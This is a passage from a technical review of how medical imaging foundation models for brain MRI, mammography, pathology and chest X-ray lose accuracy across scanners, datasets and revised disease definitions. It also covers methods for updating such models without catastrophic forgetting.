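The overall damage is probably small. A radiologist usually writes the first report before any biopsy, so that label describes what the tumour looks like. The new names mostly enter through follow-up scans, when the report repeats the pathologist's diagnosis. Prima also had its highest AUROC, 0.997, for high-grade glioma in 2023 and 2024, after the 2021 revision. But tumours like the 60-year-old's are a small minority of gliomas, so the AUROC would hardly change even if Prima got most of them wrong. Testing Prima only on tumours with a genetic diagnosis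 would show how often it rates genetically high-grade tumours as low grade.

### NeuroVFM, Neuro-VL and general-purpose models

NeuroVFM, another brain imaging model from the Michigan laboratory, avoids some of the problems with text because its pretraining uses no reports. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) gives its training data as 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes from 566,915 studies over more than two decades. During pretraining, the model predicts the embeddings of hidden regions of a scan from the visible ones. Its encoder therefore did not learn outdated tumour names, but a classifier or report-writing system built on it still needs labels or reports, which use the terminology of their time.

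A larger archive does not guarantee a better model either. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes Neuro-JEPA, which was pretrained on 1.55 million MRI sequences, less than a third as many scans as NeuroVFM, but outperformed it across three health systems and 12 public collections.

Neuro-VL uses text far more than Prima does because it answers questions and writes reports. Its archive holds 961,683 MRI and CT studies from 1995 to 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 models turned the radiologists' reports into 740,000 training examples, so an outdated definition in a report could reappear in a fluent answer to a doctor's question. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on existing scans cannot fully show how Neuro-VL would perform as patients, protocols or working practices change.

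A version of Neuro-VL also compares a patient's current scan with an earlier one. It described the changes correctly in 87.5% of questions and judged the course of the disease correctly in 96.9%. Zhao and colleagues analysed the results by the time between scans, but they do not mention separating patients whose scanner had changed. Doing so would be valuable, because the brain measurements in Basel and Minnesota showed that changing scanners can produce differences that look like disease or recovery.

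Ageing is harder to assess in general-purpose models. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026), the public datasets behind many AI models largely leave out CT and MRI scans, partly because the images can show a patient's face. GPT-5.4 scored 15.9 percentage points below Neuro-VL on average across 17 groups of questions, and OpenAI has not disclosed which medical images it used to train the model. Without the dates of those images, outsiders cannot place GPT-5.4 in a row of a drift matrix or tell which edition of the tumour classification it learned from.

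The products also change. Lyu and colleagues could not report results for OpenAI's GPT models that accept images because those models refused to diagnose from MRI scans, whereas Zhao and colleagues were able to test GPT-5.4 on thousands of questions. A hospital relying on such a model would have to watch for changes made by its supplier as well as changes in its own scans.

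## Foundation models on scanners and datasets they have not seen

Prima's developers tested it on the next year's scans from the health system that supplied its training data, so the test probably included few unfamiliar scanners. Many developers hope that if pretraining covers enough scanners, protocols and patients, a foundation model's encoder will produce nearly the same embedding for the same anatomy whichever machine made the image. A hospital could then freeze the encoder, train a small classifier on a few hundred labelled scans, and keep both when it buys a new scanner.

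Some results suggest that pretraining helps models handle unfamiliar data. The news site ecancer reports that BrainIAC, a brain MRI model from Mass General Brigham, outperformed more specialised models, especially when training data were scarce. Better evidence comes from 3DINO, which its developers pretrained on about 100,000 CT, MRI and PET scans of many parts of the body. It did much better on unfamiliar brain MRI datasets than the same network with random weights. But 3DINO still lost a quarter of its accuracy on those datasets, and BrainIAC did no better than an untrained network.

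### Seventeen brain MRI datasets

The test comes from Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*. They collected 17 public datasets of adult brain MRI, covering tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, dementia, Parkinson's disease and healthy people. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Sample up to about 300 scans from each dataset, 4,167 in all, so that no dataset dominates.
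2. Pass every scan through a frozen encoder to get its embedding.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings from 16 datasets to recognise the type of scan: T1, T1 with an injected contrast agent, T2 or FLAIR.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining dataset, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once.

AI is not needed to tell a T1 scan from a FLAIR scan, but Luu and Tuchinov chose this task because scan type is the only label that all 17 datasets share, and because it is easy. If a classifier recognises the scan type within one dataset but fails on the next, the encoder cannot have lost that information.

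They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each type of scan. Random guessing among four types would score about 0.25. The last column of the table covers the ten datasets that contain more than one type of scan.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Scan type, same dataset | Scan type, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 simple image statistics | None | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | None | 0.93 | 0.49 |
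| MedicalNet | Labelled MRI and CT | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR | CT | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM | Brain MRI with artificial changes in contrast and resolution | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D | About 22,000 CT and MRI scans | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 3DINO | About 100,000 CT, MRI and PET scans | 0.97 | 0.72 |

3DINO and SAM-Med3D beat the untrained network on all ten datasets. BrainIAC and BrainFM, which focus on the brain, did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. Their developers had pretrained them on scans with the skull digitally removed, while many of the test scans still included it. But even on the five datasets without skulls, BrainIAC reached only 0.55 and BrainFM 0.64, compared with 0.81 for 3DINO.

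Part of the difference between encoders comes from how image brightness is rescaled before it reaches the network. Each encoder is meant to be used with a particular rescaling. When Luu and Tuchinov gave 3DINO a different one, its score on unseen datasets fell from 0.72 to 0.62. When they gave MedicalNet 3DINO's rescaling, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.60. A hospital that changes its image preparation software could therefore lose as much performance as it hoped to gain from a better encoder.

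### A site signal that needs no training

Every encoder's embeddings also allowed a classifier to identify which dataset a scan came from, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95, compared with 0.06 for guessing. This dataset information might cause errors on unseen datasets. The OASIS-1 sample, for example, contains only T1 scans, so a classifier trained to identify scan type might learn to label anything resembling OASIS-1 as T1 and then mislabel a FLAIR scan from another dataset.

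The results do not fit that explanation. 3DINO was the best encoder both at identifying the dataset and on unseen datasets. With random weights, it was the worst at identifying datasets (0.79) and scored only 0.50 for scan type on unseen datasets.

In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) examined where the site information in encoder outputs comes from. Rahbar trained classifiers to identify the site from the outputs of frozen SwinUNETR encoders, using T1-weighted scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE, a collection for autism research. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.948 for an encoder pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, 0.926 for one pretrained on CT and 0.956 for an untrained one. Classifiers trained without an encoder, on scans shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 voxels, still scored 0.95. The same shrunken scans predicted sex with a score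 of only 0.33.

Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the score, so differences between the people at each site explain little of it. The signal must lie in coarse properties of the scan, such as its overall brightness pattern and framing. An auditor who finds that a model's embeddings reveal the hospital therefore learns almost nothing about the model without running the same test on an untrained copy.

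Rahbar also tested whether pretraining helped predict sex, age or autism. With one random division of the people into training and test groups, pretrained encoders were clearly ahead in 5 of 30 comparisons. Over 50 random divisions, they were clearly ahead in only one. Several studies of foundation models use cohorts much smaller than 546 people, and a single division could give similarly misleading results.

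### The same content along different directions

If the dataset signal isn't the cause, two other possibilities are that the embeddings of each new dataset all shift together, or that their positions relative to each other change. A sketch with two numbers per embedding shows why the difference matters.

In this example, each scan is a point on a graph. T1 scans in the training dataset sit at (0, 0) and T2 scans at (2, 0), and the classifier learns to call a scan T2 when its first coordinate is above 1. The two types are as cleanly separated in each of the three new datasets below as they are in the training data.

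| New dataset | T1 scans | T2 scans | Correct | Correct after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | (5, 0) | (7, 0) | 50% | 100% |
| Turned | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | 50% | 0% |

Centring means subtracting each dataset's average position, including the training data's, and then retraining the classifier. It completely repairs the shifted dataset. In the turned dataset, T2 lies above T1 instead of to its right. The classifier uses only the first number, which is the same for both types, so it does no better than chance. Centring makes results worse on the reversed dataset, where the classifier now gets every scan wrong.

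Luu and Tuchinov applied this test to the real embeddings. Centring did not significantly improve recognition of the scan type for any encoder, even when they used the correct labels to find each dataset's centre. 3DINO gained 0.06, which could be chance.

They then measured how closely the directions agree. For each type of scan in a dataset, they took the arrow from the dataset's centre to the average scan of that type, and calculated the cosine of the angle between this arrow and the average arrow in the training datasets. In the sketch, the cosine is 1 for the shifted dataset, 0 for the turned one and −1 for the reversed one. In the real data, the average cosine was between 0.11 and 0.21 for the four simplest encoders, 0.30 for BrainFM, 0.45 for 3DINO and 0.48 for SAM-Med3D. The classifier tended to do better on datasets with better agreement (a rank correlation of 0.60 over 110 pairs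 of encoder and dataset).

BrainIAC is an exception, with a cosine of 0.46 but poor results. Its arrows pointed the same way in different datasets but were short compared with the scatter of scans around them, so the types overlapped.

Part of the correlation holds almost by definition, because the score uses the new dataset's correct labels. Luu and Tuchinov therefore built a label-free version that groups the new scans into clusters and matches the clusters' arrows to the training ones. This version predicted modestly well which datasets an encoder would fail on, with an average correlation of 0.37, and did better for 3DINO (0.79) and SAM-Med3D (0.92). The classifier's average confidence had almost no predictive value (0.03), so confident scores would give a hospital little reason to trust a frozen model on new scans.

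However, no encoder predicted a person's sex well. On the ten datasets that record sex, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. Centring did help one encoder here, raising the score of the simple image statistics from 0.51 to 0.61, so a block shift was part of the problem. Broad pretraining gave 3DINO no clear advantage. It may align strong, global properties such as contrast across datasets without aligning subtle anatomy, which is closer to what a diagnosis depends on.

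The same distinction applies to the mammography tools. New thresholds corrected much of the problem in Grampian, where the scores had probably shifted together. They could not do so for the Swiss programme's Philips images, where the scores ranked the mammograms poorly.

### Four ways of erasing the dataset signal

Researchers have long tried to make models robust by deleting whatever identifies the scanner or hospital. ComBat does this for single measurements such as brain volumes. Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods that work on whole embeddings:

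- INLP trains a classifier to recognise the dataset, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats.
- LEACE calculates in one step the smallest change that stops any linear classifier from recognising the dataset.
- CORAL adjusts each dataset so that its averages, and the way its numbers vary together, match the training data.
- The adversarial method trains a small network to transform the embeddings until a second network can no longer identify the dataset.

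The table gives the balanced accuracy for scan type on unseen datasets.

| Encoder | Before | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainIAC | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Across all eight encoders, none of the 32 combinations significantly improved the results, and seven made them significantly worse. The methods did remove information that identified the dataset. For the neural networks, for example, LEACE cut the accuracy of identifying the dataset from at least 0.84 to at most 0.26.

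The reversed dataset in the sketch shows how such a method can make datasets indistinguishable and still do harm. The average position is (1, 0) in the training dataset and (−1, 0) in the reversed one, so the datasets differ in the first number. That number is also the only one that separates T1 from T2, so erasing it makes the two types of scan indistinguishable too. In the real embeddings, LEACE reduced the accuracy of recognising the scan type inside the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24 for the neural networks. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by 0.01 to 0.05.

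Rahbar reached a similar result with a different approach. Removing the site signal did not harm a classifier that gives one answer per scan, but it did harm a network that outlines brain structures. Luu and Tuchinov report that the removal also brought no significant gain on new sites, which Rahbar attributed to the embeddings carrying little clinical information to begin with. That cannot be the whole explanation, because all of Luu and Tuchinov's encoders clearly captured the scan type and removal still failed.

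Alignment helped in one task, predicting sex, where the centring test had found a shift. CORAL raised the score of the simple image statistics from 0.51 to 0.65. The test is useful in practice because it takes minutes and indicates whether alignment is worth trying.

### Travelling heads and simulated artefacts

The 17 datasets differ in their patients, diseases, hospitals and file processing as well as their scanners, so a 25-point loss between them does not estimate the loss from a scanner upgrade. To isolate the scanner's effect, researchers scan the same people on several machines, a design known as travelling heads. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes ON-Harmony, a collection of scans of 20 healthy people, each on six of eight 3-tesla scanners in Nottingham and Oxford. Nine of the people also had five repeat scans on one machine.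 Researchers need these repeats to tell whether a difference between two scanners exceeds the ordinary difference between two scans on the same machine.

Navarro-González and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models with the travelling-heads design, scanning the same 20 people on eight scanners. According to Luu and Tuchinov's summary, encoders trained with information about anatomy or age were robust to the change of scanner, while self-supervised encoders, including BrainIAC, were not. This is the closest test so far of how changing only the scanner affects an embedding.

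A plausible reason is that BrainIAC learned to match two altered copies of the same scan among copies of other scans. Both copies come from the same scanner, so any trace of the scanner that survives the alterations helps with the matching. A network trained to predict a person's age gains much less from that trace. This explanation is incomplete, because 3DINO is also self-supervised and is among the most stable encoders in other tests. The study used scans of the same 20 people throughout, so it measures how stable the embeddings are, not how accurate any diagnosis is.

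Simulation allows a larger test because researchers can alter an image in one way and leave the rest unchanged. Mielcarz and colleagues did this in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* with scans of 95 Nigerian patients with brain tumours. They applied seven artefacts at five settings each. The artefacts included noise, blur, uneven brightness, changed contrast and "ghosting", in which faint copies of the head appear beside it. They then fed the resulting 13,300 altered scans to five frozen encoders.

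They compared the embeddings before and after with a measure called linear centred kernel alignment:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the embeddings of the clean scans and Y those of the altered ones, each with its mean subtracted. If each embedding were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the clean and altered values. A score of 1 means that the scans kept their arrangement relative to one another, and a score near 0 means that they lost it.

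3DINO was the most stable overall, and BrainIAC was the most sensitive, with scores near zero for several artefacts. BrainFM fell between them, and the three models ranked in the same order on the 17 real datasets. NeuroVFM withstood blur, ghosting and changed contrast but was markedly sensitive to spikes, interference that draws stripes across the image. It was pretrained on about 50 times as many scans as 3DINO, so a larger number of scans alone doesn't make a model stable.

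A high CKA does not rule out changes that would affect a classifier with fixed weights. CKA subtracts the averages, so it misses any change that moves all the embeddings by the same amount. Plots of NeuroVFM's embeddings showed separate groups for different artefacts, although its CKA was often high. The disruption also varied with the task. Ghosting barely affected 3DINO, but it was the worst artefact for TumorSynth, a separate program that outlines brain tissue and tumours. The overlap between TumorSynth's outlines on clean and altered scans fell from 0.79 at the mildest ghosting to 0.69 at the strongest.

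### Training on the scanner's settings

A developer can train a model to recognise the scanner's influence instead of removing it. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) turned the settings in each scan's file header, such as the pulse timings and manufacturer, into short texts. They trained a network to match scans with these texts, and used the result to split every scan into a map of the anatomy and a code for its contrast. Swapping the code should change a scan's contrast without changing the brain anatomy it shows.

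On the ON-Harmony scans, this reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the site from 0.79 to 0.42. The average error in predicting a person's age from the scan hardly changed, rising from 8.80 to 8.89 years. However, an age prediction that is already off by nearly nine years is an insensitive test of whether anatomical information was lost.

The benefit for diagnosis was less clear. Avci and colleagues trained a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on ADNI scans from Siemens machines and tested it on scans from GE machines. Its balanced accuracy was 0.65 with the anatomical maps and 0.60 with the original images, a difference that could be due to chance. The method also depends on information in the image headers, which Avci and colleagues acknowledge are often incomplete or inconsistent in large archives.

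### Mammograms, tissue slides and chest X-rays

Results in breast imaging are similarly mixed, across a larger number of models. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) froze 15 encoders, trained a linear classifier for each of three tasks on one dataset, and tested it on outside datasets, 12 in all. The tasks were to rate breast density, to predict the radiologist's BI-RADS category (a standard scale of suspicion) and to recognise cancer. The table gives the average AUROC on the outside datasets for five of the encoders.

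| Encoder | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | General radiology images | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |
| DINOv3 | Everyday images | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | Everyday images, then one American mammography collection | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| MaMA | Mammograms with text | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with text | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |

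Outside the training dataset, the 15 encoders' AUROC fell by an average of 0.092 for BI-RADS and density. For cancer it rose by 0.017, but this does not show robustness. The outside datasets define cancer differently and some contain unusually many cases, so some may be easier.

Nguyen and colleagues created DINOv3-EMBED by further pretraining a model, first trained on everyday images, on mammograms from one collection. Its results on BI-RADS and cancer got worse. The models that combined mammograms with text did best, perhaps because the text directs training towards what a radiologist would report. However, MaMA and Mammo-FM had an advantage because their developers had pretrained them on EMBED, which is also one of the outside datasets for two of the tasks.

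An earlier comparison, *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025), found more benefit from specialised pretraining. Classifiers using Mammo-CLIP, another model trained on mammograms and text, did 13% better than those using DINOv2, an older model trained on everyday images. But their F1 score for diagnosis fell by up to half on datasets other than the one their training labels came from.

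Pathology images show stained slices of tissue, and laboratories differ in their stains and in the scanners they use to digitise the slides. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten public models and found that the embeddings predicted the medical centre more accurately than the tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify the centre 93% to 99% of the time for all but one model. When a classifier got the cancer type wrong, it tended to confuse the slide with slides of another type from the same centre.

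In pathology the site signal appears to cause mistakes, whereas in Luu and Tuchinov's brain scans its strength did not predict failure. These findings are compatible because a strong site signal does harm when the training data link a site with a diagnosis, as happens if one hospital supplies most of the cases of one cancer.

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* (2026) reports that when the slide scanner changed, the downstream classifiers' AUROC stayed mostly stable but their calibration did not, so the same risk score corresponded to different actual risks on different scanners. A laboratory that checked only AUROC would have missed this problem.

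There is too little evidence on chest X-ray vision-language models. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) began with images alone, training a small network's classifier on ChestX-ray14 and testing it on CheXpert. The AUROC was 0.87 when the network had been pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays and 0.82 when it had been pretrained on labelled everyday photographs.

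Bouaziz and colleagues then trained a network to match PadChest X-rays with their reports and tested whether it could find the right entry for X-rays from OpenI, another public collection, among 6,800 candidates. It ranked the correct entry in the top ten in about 0.2% of cases, compared with 0.15% by chance. They interpret this as weak transfer, but the network had barely learned the task even on PadChest, where it scored only about 0.25%, compared with 0.07% by chance. Many X-rays also have nearly identical reports, and the scoring counted an equivalent report as a mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much performance a competent vision-language model would lose on a new dataset.

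### Fine-tuning, breadth and time

A fair objection to most of these tests is that they freeze the encoder, which is the least demanding way to use a foundation model. Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights. In Bouaziz and colleagues' X-ray test, adjusting the last block of the network raised the AUROC on the unseen hospital from 0.82 to 0.85 when the encoder was pretrained on photographs, and from 0.87 to 0.88 when it was pretrained on X-rays. The records needed to calculate how much these figures vary between training runs are unavailable, so the smaller gain may be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues left fine-tuning for future work, and Luu and Tuchinov regard adapting the encoder with labelled scans from the new source as the practical option for public datasets.

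*Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (Akinmuleya, Akano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers could distinguish dementia, Parkinson's disease and good health in scans of 88 people from three Nigerian centres, with scanners of 0.3 to 1.5 tesla. With T1 and T2 scans together, classifiers trained on frozen embeddings from the foundation models BrainIAC, NeuroVFM and Primus assigned almost everyone to the dementia group. A small network trained from scratch on the same patients reached a balanced accuracy of 0.48, where guessing gives 0.33.

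Neither result would be useful in a clinic. The healthy volunteers were about 30 years younger than the patients on average, so the network trained from scratch could have told the groups apart partly by detecting age, and maps of its attention showed a suspicious hotspot at the edge of the image. The comparison still undermines the claim that a frozen foundation model is the safe choice when data are scarce. However, each classifier had only about 60 people to learn from, and a more careful training procedure might have improved some of them.

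The case for broader pretraining is stronger. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D were trained with different methods but reached similar results on the 17 datasets, which suggests that the variety of their training scans mattered. The 3DINO network with random weights scored 0.50, so its design does not explain the results. In pathology, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites Kömen and colleagues' analysis of 20 models, in which those with larger training sets tended to be more robust to differences between medical centres (a correlation of 0.69). None was fully robust, however, and correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings did not eliminate the losses.

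The effect of broad pretraining is hard to separate from other differences between models. The brain MRI test included only two broadly pretrained encoders, and *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* found no simple relation between robustness and the amount of training data. In mammography, however, a model trained on everyday images did better than several trained on medical images.

The most direct evidence of how foundation models perform over time comes from outside imaging. In research published in 2023, foundation models pretrained on health records lost less of their performance in later years than simpler models did. This tests ageing better than any comparison between datasets, and it gives a reason to expect some benefit from pretraining. But health records consist largely of codes that a hospital can translate when they change, and no similar table exists for converting the texture of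 one scanner's images into another's. To find out whether the benefit carries over, imaging researchers would have to compare foundation models with ordinary networks on dated scans.

### One new scanner at one hospital

The cross-dataset tests cannot show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by replacing one scanner, but they can identify encoders that may be unreliable. BrainIAC did poorly in tests with unseen datasets, simulated artefacts and travelling volunteers, and tests this different are unlikely to share the same flaw.

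The hospital can run a small travelling-heads study of its own by scanning a dozen volunteers on the old and new machines, and a few of them twice on the old one. It can then check whether the embeddings differ more between machines than between repeat scans, and whether the difference affects the classifier's scores, since some changes in an embedding do not change the score. If every volunteer's embedding has shifted by about the same amount in the same direction, subtracting that shift may be enough. If the embeddings have shifted in different directions, subtraction will fail, as it did for the turned dataset, and the hospital will need labelled scans from the new machine.

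Paired scans also make a more ambitious correction possible. Luu and Tuchinov point to a method that successfully corrected embeddings using scans of the same people under different conditions. From these pairs, the algorithm can learn what the scanner changed and what it left alone, which it could not learn from dataset labels. Scans of healthy volunteers can't reveal every effect of the new machine, though, because it might change how a tumour or a bleed looks.

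## Updating a model without losing what it could do

When tests show that a new scanner or patient group has made a model less accurate, its developers can repair it in ways that range from changing one number to retraining the whole model.

### Five kinds of update

The table lists the options from cheapest to most expensive, for a model that consists of an encoder and a small classifier.

| Update | Labels | Computing | What to test again |
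|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Recent cases with known outcomes | Almost none | Sensitivity, specificity and recall rate on each scanner |
| Recalibrate the scores | The current prevalence, or recent cases with known outcomes | Almost none | Whether predicted risks match real ones |
| Retrain the small classifier | Labelled scans from every scanner in use | Low, because the encoder processes each scan only once | Diagnostic accuracy on every scanner |
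| Fine-tune the encoder | Usually more labelled scans, from old and new scanners | Minutes for a small network, far longer for a large one | The same, plus every other classifier that uses the encoder |
| Pretrain again | A large archive, then labels for every classifier | About 50 days on one machine for Prima | Everything, as for a new model |

The type of failure narrows the choice of update. If the AUROC is steady but the recall rate has jumped, as in Grampian, a new threshold may be enough, and unsupervised prediction alignment can do the same without diagnoses. If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, developers can recalibrate it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes seven models for predicting acute kidney injury whose ranking of patients held steady over nine years while their risk estimates became less accurate. If the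 ranking has deteriorated, developers have to change the model's weights.

Concept drift requires new labels. Retraining the classifier on them works only if the embeddings capture the features that the new definition of the disease depends on. An encoder that never learned to detect the faint signs of a tumour mutation would need fine-tuning as well.

Obtaining labels often takes longer than retraining a model. Ong and colleagues used a method called Noisy Student to reduce the number of labels needed. Their model for outlining the layers of the retina did badly on scans from a different device. They had this original model outline the new device's scans, then trained a "student" model on those outlines while distorting the images. The distortion teaches the student to ignore differences between devices. In the example they show, the student correctly outlined a scan on which the original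 model had failed. But a student can also learn the original model's consistent mistakes, so developers still need some expert labels to test it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model trains on new data. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes, and training changes them to suit the new data.

Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying two measurements by two weights and adding the results. The old scanner records an abnormality as (1, 0) and the new one records it as (0.5, 0.5), but the correct score is 1 on both. With weights of (1, 0), the model scores 1 on the old scanner and only 0.5 on the new one. Ordinary training on the new scanner's images raises both weights equally, to (1.5, 0.5). This corrects the score on the new scanner but raises the score on the old one to 1.5. Weights of (1, 1) would have given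 the correct score on both.

Forgetting matters because hospitals rarely replace all their scanners at once. Suppose 70% of a hospital's scans come from a new machine, and a model is right on 80% of those and 90% of the old machine's scans. After an update, it is right on 90% of the new machine's scans and 75% of the old one's. Overall accuracy rises from 83% to 85.5%, but patients scanned on the old machine are worse off. Guan and colleagues warn that forgetting can similarly affect rare conditions and small groups of patients, which barely influence an average.

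*Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes the main defences:

- Rehearsal mixes stored older examples into the new training data. In the example above, it would lead to weights of (1, 1), but the hospital has to keep old patients' scans and have permission to reuse them.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It would hold the first weight near 1 and let the second one rise, because the second had no effect on the old scanner's score.
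- Expandable networks add new weights for new tasks.

These methods often need careful tuning. Developers can also restrict which layers may change, but *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) found a trade-off in models that outline structures on gynaecological scans. Adapting only the layers near the narrow middle of the network preserved earlier abilities, but the models learned little of the new task. Adapting more layers improved performance on the new task but sharply increased forgetting, even when the average change in the weights was similar.

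Developers sometimes want a model to forget outdated disease definitions. Rehearsal on brain scans from 2012 would reinforce the tumour classification of that time unless someone relabelled the scans first. A hospital that still uses old scanners but has adopted new disease definitions needs the old images with up-to-date labels.

### Alcmaeon: freezing part of the network

*A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) describes Alcmaeon, a model expanded one clinical domain at a time in an attempt to avoid forgetting what it had already learned. It learns without labels by compressing brain scans and reconstructing them. The team first trained it on UK Biobank, a large dataset of mostly healthy people, then on healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, child development and psychiatry, and finally on adult brain tumours. In total,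 they used more than 425,000 MRI volumes and maps derived from them.

Their method, Graph-Blueprint Pruning, divides the network into modules and freezes the most important ones after each domain:

1. Pass sample scans from the latest domain through the network. For every module, calculate the average of |a × ∂L/∂a|, where a is the module's output and L is the model's error. The result is large if the module is active and the error is sensitive to its output.
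2. Combine this with a measure of how much the module contributes to the main patterns across the samples.
3. Freeze the modules with the highest scores among those still free to change.
4. Train the remaining modules on the next domain, and repeat.

Frozen modules still process every scan, so the model can use their outputs on later domains without changing their weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) only discourages changes to important weights, whereas freezing prevents them.

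Mamalakis and colleagues compared the method with EWC and with ordinary fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting. They measured reconstruction quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). PSNR, in decibels, is based on the brightness error in each voxel, and 10 decibels more means one-tenth of the squared error. SSIM compares local patterns, and 1 means the images are identical. They defined forgetting as the drop from a domain's best PSNR to its final one.

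| | Ordinary fine-tuning | EWC | Graph-Blueprint Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, one scan per input | 5.93 dB | 10.20 dB | 0.03 dB |
| Forgetting, two scans per input | 3.00 dB | 12.13 dB | 0.87 dB |
| Final average SSIM, one scan per input | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| Final average SSIM, two scans per input | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.688 |

Training on the tumour scans reduced performance on earlier tasks the most. After training on them with one scan per input, the EWC model's PSNR on healthy ageing was 10.1 decibels, compared with 25.6 for the model with frozen modules. On images scaled from 0 to 1, these correspond to typical errors of about 31% and 5% of the brightness range. EWC led to more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, although it is designed to prevent forgetting, so its penalty may have been poorly tuned.

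However, freezing left the protected model with the lowest SSIM, because SSIM was part of the training objective and the other methods had more freedom to improve it. It also learned the new domain less well. When the score included the empty background around the head, the protected model reached 22.75 decibels on tumour scans, compared with 24.45 for the ordinary model. In the same test, EWC's scores on earlier domains barely changed, but it reached only 19.26 decibels on tumour scans. A model's scores on earlier domains can therefore stay stable because it has hardly learned anything new.

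EWC's large loss in reconstruction quality had little effect on two medical prediction tasks that used the models' embeddings. In distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, the AUROC was 0.820 with frozen modules, 0.811 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.809 with EWC. In ranking 1,551 people with glioma by their risk of death, frozen modules and EWC both scored 0.601, where 0.5 is chance. Frozen modules were clearly better at predicting outcomes after tumour surgery, with an accuracy of 0.75 compared with 0.59 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.44 for EWC, but that test included only 49 patients from one hospital.

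After Alcmaeon was trained on the tumour domain, about 58% of its modules could still change (70 of 120 in the image generator and 86 of 149 in the encoder and decoder). The method freezes a share of the remaining modules each time, so another sequence of the same length might leave about a third free (0.58 × 0.58). A hospital that treated every new scanner as a new domain would eventually have a model that could hardly learn. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that future versions may need to share, compress or release frozen capacity.

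The researchers tested only one order of domains, and the patients, diseases, hospitals and scanners all changed from one domain to the next. They didn't test a scanner upgrade at a single hospital, so the results show how well the model handled much larger changes than most hospitals will see. They also shrank the scans to 64 voxels a side, which probably removes small lesions.

### ReclAIm: software agents that fine-tune a model

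*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) automates the steps that hospital staff would otherwise have to perform. A user types a request, such as to check whether a classifier has got worse, and a "master" agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assigns the work to three others. One trains and runs image classifiers, one compares their results with earlier ones, and one fine-tunes any model that has declined. The agents work by calling fixed software tools.

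The researchers trained 18 classifiers on five public collections of MRI, CT and X-ray images. They used 60% of each collection for development, 20% to check for a decline in performance and 20% for fine-tuning. The agents fine-tuned a model if any measure, such as precision for a single class, fell by more than 5%, which happened for eight of the 18. The table shows the accuracy of four of those eight.

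| Network and task | Split of the data | Original test | Monitoring data | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, enlarged heart on X-ray | By date | 83.2% | 74.1% | 82.8% |
| VGG16, enlarged heart on X-ray | By date | 85.7% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| InceptionV3, COVID-19 on CT | Random | 91.5% | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| EfficientNet, type of brain tumour on MRI | Random | 96.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% |

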